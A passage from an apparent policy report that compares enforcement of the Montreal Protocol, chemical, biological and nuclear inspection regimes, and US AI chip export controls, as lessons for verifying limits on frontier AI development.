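A country that stayed out of the protocol could have attracted the factories that members were closing. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* contains the rules meant to prevent this. From 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. Further rules covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and discouraged members from selling CFC technology to non-members. A non-member could avoid the trade bans by proving that it kept to the limits anyway.

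The treaty also asked governments to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator's pipes, but cannot tell which solvent was used to clean a circuit board. A ban on importing goods designed with a forbidden AI model would have the same problem.

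The trade bans influenced some countries more than others. Jha and Hoffmann's collection of case studies for the UN's trade and development body, *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, includes Thailand, which made no CFCs and would have lost its main suppliers by staying out. It joined in 1989. South Korea had a similar reason to join, because the protocol affected about 42 percent of its electronics exports. But it waited until 1992, which suggests the threat to its trade was not enough on its own. India, which made its own CFCs mostly for its own market, cared more about money and technology. It also joined in 1992, after members agreed to add $80 million to the treaty's fund to cover India and China.

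### Substitutes that were not yet on sale

Governments signed the protocol before they knew what would replace CFCs. The leading candidate for refrigerators, HFC-134a, does not damage the ozone layer, but in 1987 it existed only in laboratory quantities. In 1988 an expert panel convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that new substitutes would take five to ten years to reach the market. It also found that the biggest obstacle was the lack of global limits on CFCs, since no company wanted to build a factory for a more expensive chemical while the cheap one was legal.

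The chemical companies ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial HFC-134a plants in 1990, only two years later. Early forecasts had put its price at three to eight times that of CFCs. By 2015 it cost about $7 a kilogram, slightly more than twice the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs in the 1980s, according to Seidel and colleagues.

Many CFC users did not need a related chemical as a replacement. Some spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, electronics firms found ways to solder without having to clean afterwards, and repair shops recycled more and fixed leaks. Seidel and colleagues cite two estimates that chemicals related to CFCs replaced only 15 to 20 percent of the CFCs the world would otherwise have used.

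### What patent owners asked India and South Korea to pay

A few large companies owned the patents on making HFC-134a, so they could refuse to let competitors use their processes. One of them asked an Indian CFC producer for $25 million for the technology, according to the case study of India in Jha and Hoffmann's collection. The company also suggested a joint venture with itself as majority owner, or limits on exports from India. The Indian firm rejected all of these proposals. It had reason to fear that the company did not want a new competitor.

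Estimates differ on whether $25 million was excessive. The case study cites an estimate that the technology was worth at most $8 million, and industry sources, who spoke for the buyers, thought $2 million was the limit because the price of HFC-134a was falling. A study for the World Bank had estimated $10 million to $25 million, which put the owner's price at the top of that range.

South Korean firms also complained of exorbitant royalties. According to a report quoted in Third World Network's *Practical Examples and Experiences on Patent Related Impediments to Transfer of Technology* (2014), a submission by a campaign group, some patent owners refused to license HFC-134a to them at all, and local firms spent $12 million over six years developing their own technology. One Korean refrigerator maker spent $16 million on a new compressor, then discovered a conflicting Japanese patent and needed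 another year to avoid infringing it.

The governments could have considered compulsory licences, which let a company use a patented invention without the owner's consent in return for payment. The World Trade Organization's rules allow them under certain conditions, but according to the Korean case study, the procedure was too slow and demanding, especially for small firms.

Patents did not keep either country from giving up CFCs, because a country could buy the substitute instead of making it. The average price of HFC-134a imported into South Korea fell from $15,000 a tonne in 1992 to about $4,400 in 1996. South Korea had already reduced its consumption of controlled substances from 0.62 kilograms per person in 1992 to 0.29 in 1993. The patents mainly affected what the substitutes cost and who could profit from them. That mattered to the Indian producers, who risked losing their business,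 and possibly to poor asthma patients, because inhalers without CFCs were expected to be much more expensive, according to the Indian study.

The owners' advantage did not last. DuPont filed the first patent on a process for making HFC-134a in 1980, and production in developing countries began to grow quickly around 2005, after the early patents had expired. Seidel and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of the delay was due to patents and how much to low demand. The Indian company SRF eventually made HFC-134a with technology developed in India. By 2025 India was complaining about dumping instead, and a document from an Indian anti-dumping inquiry, published by World Trade Scanner (2025), lists more than 20 Chinese companies in the HFC-134a trade.

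The dispute has returned with the next generation of refrigerants, because HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas and governments agreed in 2016 to phase it down too. Honeywell patented the use of one replacement, HFO-1234yf, in car air conditioners. A patent on a use can restrict even a company that has found its own way to make the chemical. *A monopoly like none other*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, estimated the extra cost at $200 to $300 per car. In 2015, the Japanese company Daikin instead offered all manufacturers free use of 93 of its patents related to another refrigerant, HFC-32.

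### What Article 10A promised and what the fund paid

The 1987 treaty promised developing countries technical assistance. In 1990 governments added Article 10A, which requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reach developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This duty applies to governments, but private companies owned most of the technology, and the article does not cap prices or force owners to sell. India wanted to place a duty on the owners, with the fund compensating those who could not afford to offer fair terms.

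That fund, the Multilateral Fund, also dates from the 1990 negotiations. Developed countries pay into it to cover the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. It had supported projects worth about $3.2 billion by the end of 2014. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the money.

The Multilateral Fund's rules list "cost of patents and designs and incremental costs of royalties" among the eligible expenses, although Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* claimed that the fund did not cover the high cost of patents and royalties. But the fund rarely paid for them directly, and Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, found only a few examples. An Indian maker of chlorinated rubber received $238,000 for a process that another Indian company had patented. A Philippine tobacco company won approval for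 royalties on a method of puffing up tobacco leaves, but the patent had expired by the time the project started, so no royalties were due.

Seidel and Ye explain that many substitutes were never under patent, that owners often had not filed patents in the countries concerned, and that sellers included the cost of patents in the price of equipment. They did not check all of the fund's projects, and employees of Honeywell, Daikin and other patent owners commented on their work. Their explanation is plausible for companies that used CFCs, but less so for the Indian producers, who wanted to make the substitute themselves. In the 1990s the fund would not support India's own research unless India gave up any later claim for money to buy the technology.

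The fund did pay producers to close. It approved $150 million for China in 1999 and $82 million for India in 2000, amounts based mainly on the profits their CFC factories would lose. China spent $17 million of its share on an HFC-134a plant that used a Chinese company's own patents.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

When developed countries stopped making CFCs, factories in Russia and in developing countries kept making them. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, so smugglers could undercut legal sellers and still make a large profit. In Miami, officials reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide, but that was less than 2 percent of what the world had produced in 1986.

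Many smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs were legal to trade and chemically identical to new ones. In 1997 governments agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which let officials compare countries' records. They also added Article 4A, reproduced by the University of Oregon, which requires a country that misses its deadline for ending production to ban exports of used and recycled material. Smugglers there can no longer pass off new CFCs as recycled exports.

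### How scientists found illegal CFC-11

The most serious known violation came after the global deadline of 2010. It involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Scientists discovered it without access to any factory, because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for about 50 years. Stations far from any industry measure its concentration, and scientists can calculate the world's emissions from the change:

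emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed naturally

Suppose the air contains 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and natural processes destroy one-fiftieth of it, 110,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes a year, emissions must be 60,000 tonnes. If the fall later slows to 30,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 80,000. The lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain, but this hardly affects the estimated rise. If natural processes destroyed only 100,000 tonnes a year, both estimates of emissions would be 10,000 tonnes lower and the rise would still be 20,000.

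Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, and *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* notes that uncertainty about these leaks makes it hard to measure illegal production. But the leaks should fall over time as the stock shrinks. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the rise in emissions at about 30 percent and concludes that only new production in violation of the protocol could explain it.

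In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. They combined measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with wind models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts eastern China's share of the global increase at around 60 percent. Nobody has located the rest with the same confidence, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

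The air measurements could not identify the companies. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their level before the rise.

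The violation had lasted for about five years before scientists published evidence of it, and foam made in that period will keep leaking for decades. Companies can also still legally make CFCs if they convert them entirely into other chemicals, and inspectors find this production harder to check. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, a study from 2024, found signs that it was growing and that countries were not fully reporting it.

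### Would the same approach work for AI?

Rules on frontier models would be easier to enforce because only a few companies can train these models, and those companies rely on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers. A government could limit what these companies train or release without monitoring every user, much as the protocol limited CFC production at factories without monitoring households. A ban on nudify tools lacks this advantage because they have far more makers.

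Substitutes help some AI bans and not others. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which chemical provided it. Similarly, most users of image generators can do what they want with one that refuses to undress people. A ban on developing more capable models is different, because customers would be paying for the greater ability itself. DuPont could expect to sell a substitute after the ban on CFCs, but a laboratory that stopped training larger models might have nothing comparable to sell. Poorer countries might also repeat India's demand and agree to give up a forbidden open-weight model only if they got affordable access to a permitted one.

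Forbidden AI is much harder to detect from outside than CFC-11 emissions. Scientists on a distant island can measure CFC-11 that was released elsewhere. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but neither shows whether it is training a forbidden model or running a legal one. A model on a home computer uses less electricity and gives off less heat, and only services that advertise, such as nudify sites, are easy to find.

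Existing copies are the greatest disadvantage for AI rules compared with the Montreal Protocol. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts* uses the term "banks" for the CFCs in old equipment. These slowly leak away, and a refrigerator that has lost its CFCs needs a refill from a supply that the treaty has cut off. Model weights do not leak away, and people can copy them without a factory. If governments had banned CFCs after people had learned to duplicate them at home, closing the factories would have achieved little. A limit on AI production therefore has to apply before anyone publishes the weights.

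## Inspecting industries that have secrets: chemical plants, biological laboratories and uranium centrifuges

Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 from a distant island because it escaped into the air. Nerve agents, germs and enriched uranium mostly stay inside the building where people make them, so inspectors usually have to go in. Once inside, they may also see trade secrets unrelated to weapons, such as a company's cheaper way of making a drug. Governments found workable rules for inspecting chemical plants and uranium centrifuges, but tried and failed to do so for biological laboratories.

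### What chemical companies have to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member countries. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ballpoint pen ink, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with ingredients that have almost no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in very large amounts, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that companies now use to make plastics.

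Companies that handle more than certain amounts report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the deadlines. Governments must declare the past year's activities within 90 days after the year ends. They must declare planned work before the year begins, at least 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 chemicals and at least 60 days ahead for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

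The treaty also covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to switch to them. A country must declare a site if it made more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

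Inspectors then check whether a plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A Schedule 2 site gets 48 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 sites and the unlisted plants get 120 hours' notice for a visit of at most 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these shorter visits a year.

The OPCW has probably now carried out well over 4,000 industry inspections. It reported 2,000 by April 2011, at more than 1,500 facilities in over 80 countries (OPCW, 2011), and the 3,000th in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). It planned 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. When it announced its 1,000th inspection in July 2001, it was also counting inspections of weapons depots and destruction sites (OPCW, 2001).

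These inspections mostly check what governments have chosen to declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the OPCW (2026) has found further evidence that the former regime withheld information about the programme's extent. In November 2025 and January 2026, after the regime fell, inspectors visited eight undeclared sites that may have been part of it. The new government's help made these visits much easier, but inspectors can't count on a change of government.

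### Managed access and the Confidentiality Annex

To deal with hidden sites, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member country, declared or not. Because that place could be a military base or a factory with trade secrets, the treaty provides for managed access, in which the inspected country may shield unrelated secrets but must still show that it complies.

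A plant manager can remove papers, cover control panels and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. The manager can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists, so the inspectors learn that a tank contains no sarin without learning the recipe of the new pesticide inside it. If there are many similar rooms, the inspectors may have to choose a few at random, but the manager cannot steer them away from a particular room because they make the choice.

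Under managed access, a manager who covers a tank must still make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has no forbidden purpose. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Nobody knows, therefore, how well these rules would work against a government determined to hide a weapon.

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also limits what the OPCW may collect and what happens to it afterwards. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs for its work. Inspectors must take as little confidential material away from a site as possible, and their colleagues may see it only if they need to. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff must keep secrets even after they leave, and they each sign a secrecy agreement that lasts until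 five years after their employment ends.

The United States wanted more protection than this. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 on the condition that no sample leave the country for analysis. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Another country could copy these exceptions and use them to hide a weapon.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

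American chemical companies advised the negotiators of a treaty that sends foreign inspectors into chemical plants, and they hosted trial inspections. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that the industry also pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. It largely got them, so inspectors visit most plants only occasionally, for a day.

The companies also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and a ban on nerve agents cost them almost nothing because they made their money from products such as plastics and pesticides. Staying outside the treaty could have cost them much more, because from 2000 members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, a rule similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. The American industry's association warned the Senate that companies could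 lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join.

If a treaty limited AI developers' most capable models, the developers might have no substitute to sell. But they might accept inspections more readily under a narrower ban, such as one on models designed to help people make biological weapons.

### Why the biological protocol collapsed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons programmes based on germs or toxins, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a huge one, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

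The United States rejected this text on 25 July 2001 and said that no changes could make it acceptable. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's main objection to biological inspections was that they would not find anything. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and for economic reasons there are few such plants. If a country leaves one out of its declaration, the omission is itself suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could work on weapons. Mahley put the number of relevant facilities in the United States alone in the thousands or even tens of thousands, and that number kept changing. Inspectors would have visited a small, almost random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He said the United States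 had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate information.

Mahley also argued that visits would endanger confidential business information. A visitor to a drug factory could infer from its capacity how large a market the company expects, and from the arrangement of its equipment how it keeps costs down. Because so many ordinary-looking details can be valuable, the company would have to cover much of the factory, which would make it look as if it had something to hide. A competitor or hostile government could spread a false accusation, and the company might have to reveal secrets to refute it.

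The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, which gave it another reason to object. Full declarations could have shown an attacker where American defences were weak, and shortening them would have made it easier for a cheater to hide violations. Six weeks later, The New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects, including one in which a team had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market. The project supported Mahley's point that such a factory is hard to detect, but it also showed that the government had sensitive work to protect.

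The last major dispute was over export controls, which the United States and its allies coordinate for dangerous biological and chemical goods through the Australia Group. Some countries wanted such arrangements to end for members of the protocol. Mahley refused to give up export controls he considered useful in return for a protocol he did not trust. He also quoted a delegation that wanted to delete the references to confidential business information because only "a few advanced countries" cared about it.

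The business argument probably would not have defeated the protocol alone. The United States had accepted similar risks for its chemical plants four years earlier. Mahley said he could not accept the protocol's risks because he saw no corresponding benefit, so better prospects of finding weapons might have changed that judgment. The argument still mattered in Washington, where the drug companies' association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits and the Senate would have had to approve the protocol.

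Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, consider the US rejection of the chairman's text an error. They point out that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had supported the text as the basis for a final decision. But the Acronym Institute, which followed the negotiations, reported suspicions that some delegations had endorsed it for political advantage because they expected the Americans to reject it. Other disputes could also have stopped the talks later.

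Supporters of the protocol wanted visits to make a government less confident that it could hide a weapon, though they did not expect a visit to prove a laboratory innocent. A cheater would have had to submit false declarations, keep matching records and prepare its staff for questions, and any mistake might have led to an investigation. Mahley thought this would deter very few cheaters. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because the protocol never came into force and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections.

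### How inspectors check centrifuges without learning their design

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the type that most reactors and some bombs use. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. One centrifuge raises it only slightly, so operators connect many of them in groups called cascades. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb.

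Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore have to check what an enrichment plant produces. But the owners keep the design of the centrifuges secret, both to protect it from competitors and because an inspector who learned how to build a good centrifuge could help another country make a bomb. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* recounts that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs and that his network later gave Iran the know-how to begin its own programme.

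Inspectors can do much of their work outside the halls that contain the machines. They weigh and analyse the uranium that enters the plant (F), the enriched product (P) and the depleted waste (W). If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, the amounts must satisfy two equations:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Suppose a plant receives 100 tonnes of uranium with 0.7 percent uranium-235 and turns it into a product with 4.2 percent and waste with 0.2 percent. It should end up with 12.5 tonnes of product and 87.5 tonnes of waste. If the inspectors find only 12 tonnes of product, half a tonne is missing. They can calculate this without knowing how the centrifuges work.

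An operator can cheat with uranium that never appears in the records, and the figures can still balance. It could bring in an undeclared supply, enrich it at night and remove the product before the next inspection. It could also reconnect the cascades to enrich uranium far beyond the declared level. Inspectors need to see the centrifuge halls to detect either. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly about access to sensitive areas, had delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

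In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to resolve the dispute. They worked with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. After two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", as Menzel (1984) calls it in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*.

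Under this arrangement, inspectors can make a limited number of unannounced visits to a cascade hall each year, and the operator must let them in within two hours of a request. That gives staff time to cover a dismantled machine, but not to undo a major change to the pipes. The inspectors follow an agreed route, look for unexpected pipes, valves or uranium containers, and may measure radiation. The machines stay closed, so the inspectors can see how they are connected but not the spinning parts inside.

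Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business but did not agree at first, and Walker found that their attempts to form a common position caused considerable tension. By late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own agreement with the inspectors about the plant at Almelo. Walker nevertheless thinks that the joint approach produced a better result than the Dutch could have negotiated alone.

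In the 1990s IAEA inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the cloths to a laboratory, which can find tiny particles of highly enriched uranium. The particles show how far the uranium was enriched but little about the machine that enriched it. They can also be ambiguous. Some of the particles found in Iran in 2003 had apparently arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

None of these methods helps at a plant that inspectors don't know about. Iran Watch notes that more powerful centrifuges would let a country use smaller plants, which are easier to hide.

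### The trade-off between assurance and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why some inspection agreements succeed and others never start. A country will only trust an agreement if it has a good chance of catching the other side cheating. But the access it needs for this may also reveal the other side's weaknesses. Their mathematical model comes down to a simple condition:

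least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that is safe to give

Inspectors need more access if permitted and forbidden work look alike, but the owner can safely give less if the building also contains other secrets. When both are true, there may be no amount of access that satisfies both countries. Managed access and the two-hour rule for centrifuges help because they let inspectors learn more about compliance for each secret they might see.

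Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme example. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed its own people in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections mainly because they threatened Saddam's safety, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman may underestimate other motives, but the case shows why an inspected country has to trust the inspectors' employer as well as the inspectors.

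The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the same problem more successfully when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but they withdrew the proposal after realising that it would give Soviet inspectors the same right to enter American weapons factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory that made permitted missiles, for example, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

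Vaynman and Volpe apply similar reasoning to 24 military technologies. They ask whether civilian and military versions are easy to tell apart, and how widely armies and companies use the technology. Four examples show the range:

| Technology | Do civilian and military versions look alike? | How widely do people use it? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | No | For a few purposes | Limits, at first without inspectors |
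| Warships between the world wars | No | Ships have many purposes | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear fuel production | Yes | For a few purposes | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Yes | For many purposes | A ban without inspectors |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". They place five technologies there, including drones and cyber weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found that covers any of the five.

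Chemical weapons fit this scheme less well. Industry uses chemicals almost everywhere, and a pesticide plant can resemble a nerve agent plant. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in a more hopeful category because armies used them for only a few purposes, but they also describe biological weapons as having a narrow military role. Mahley's explanation, that dangerous chemical production needs fewer and more recognisable plants, seems more convincing because inspectors can use it.

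### Three inspections or seven?

Even when both sides accept inspections in principle, they have to agree on how many to allow. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, describes the negotiations in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect tremors from an underground explosion but could not always distinguish them from those of an earthquake, so someone would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

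Neither number came from a scientific calculation, but the choice between them affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that instruments record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would catch at least one test about 50 percent of the time, and seven would do so about 81 percent of the time. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 6 and 14 percent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also fail to find the evidence.

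More inspections would have given the Americans more assurance, but the Soviets saw inspections as opportunities to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty. In August 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They did not ban underground tests, which they continued for more than 25 years.

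### Where do AI data centres belong on this scale?

Vaynman and Volpe group AI with biotechnology. A military AI system may look the same as a civilian one, so an inspector would need to study its inner workings. But armies and companies use AI for so many purposes that this access could expose many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what countries do with AI rather than what they possess. They admit that under such a rule, other countries could respond only after the damage was done.

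The article in War on the Rocks places large data centres between missiles and biotechnology. A data centre for training frontier models needs thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers, and a great deal of power and cooling. Satellites can find such a building much more easily than a small laboratory. However, the same chips may train a commercial model and analyse military intelligence on the same day. An inspector checking one training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models.

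The two assessments are partly about different things. Vaynman and Volpe mainly consider military uses of AI. A ban on those resembles the ban on biological weapons, because a finished model can run in many ordinary-looking places. A limit on training very large models is closer to the inspection of centrifuges. In both cases, the same machines in a large, expensive plant can do permitted or forbidden work, and inspectors might learn a lot by measuring how much work the machines do.

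Data centres are still likely to be harder to inspect than enrichment plants. An enrichment plant does one job and is usually separate from the rest of the economy, while a data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can detect and has to be kept somewhere, whereas a company can copy a finished model and delete the original. Engineers have proposed chips that could prove how they were used without revealing the training process, but a rival government would have to trust the chips.

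Inspectors' records may become a bigger problem for AI than for the chemical industry. An OPCW finding that a sample contains no sarin will reveal little more in ten years than it does today. But the War on the Rocks article warns that future AI systems could combine old records of chip use with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption to work out a laboratory's plans. The Confidentiality Annex's rule about collecting only the minimum information would therefore matter even more for data centres.

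There is also no AI equivalent of the OPCW or the IAEA. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA methods. She rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as having low feasibility for now, more because no international body has the power to demand one than because of technical difficulty. Governments also had to create the OPCW before anyone could declare a chemical plant to it. A public database of news, research papers and chip shipments would be much easier to create, since it needs nobody's permission.

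They would do the same for AI only if the leading countries wanted it. A country that expects its lead to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to let a rival watch its data centres. Delay could also make inspections harder. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with a few hundred chips instead of many thousands, inspectors would have to search for small rooms of ordinary-looking computers. Their task would then resemble the one Mahley considered hopeless for biological laboratories.

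## Export controls on AI chips: how well a control on hardware holds

A government that cannot inspect another country's data centres can still try to keep the best chips out of them. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022. Officials can enforce such a control without interpreting a model or learning a developer's secrets, and nobody can copy a chip as easily as model weights. But a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars is small enough to smuggle, and a company in China can use chips in Malaysia over the internet.

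### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, along with almost all other chips of comparable quality. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells these. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping any to China.

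The United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American software or equipment. TSMC needs both, so the United States can control chips that it does not make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips through this narrow supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

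Intellectual property helps enforce export controls by limiting how many companies can supply chipmaking machines. A rival that copied ASML's patented inventions could not lawfully sell its machines where the patents are in force. Patents alone would not hold back China, since anyone can read them and a Chinese court might not enforce them against a Chinese company. Know-how is a bigger obstacle because ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades learning to produce the light their machines use and polish the mirrors that direct it, and they never published much of what they learned.

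TSMC sued SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, over patents and trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million in 2009. The lawsuits made SMIC's progress more expensive but did not stop it from becoming China's most advanced chipmaker.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

The Commerce Department defines controlled chips mainly by their performance. It now uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

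TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

A numerical limit is easy to apply, but companies can design chips to stay below it. The 2022 rule covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The department closed this gap in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the much slower H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department restricted them in April 2025.

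The department lifted that restriction in July 2025, and in December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which were subject to a 25 percent tariff on the way to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

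The Chinese government then withheld approval for large imports of the chips because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the United States had already allowed the export of these chips.

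On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the latest quarter but was "no longer shipping" them. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Gregory Allen, a technology policy expert, told a House committee in 2025 that, according to his industry sources, large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent probability that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It uses H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in speed.

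Epoch combined two estimates. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing or left the legal supply chain, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation is roughly:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

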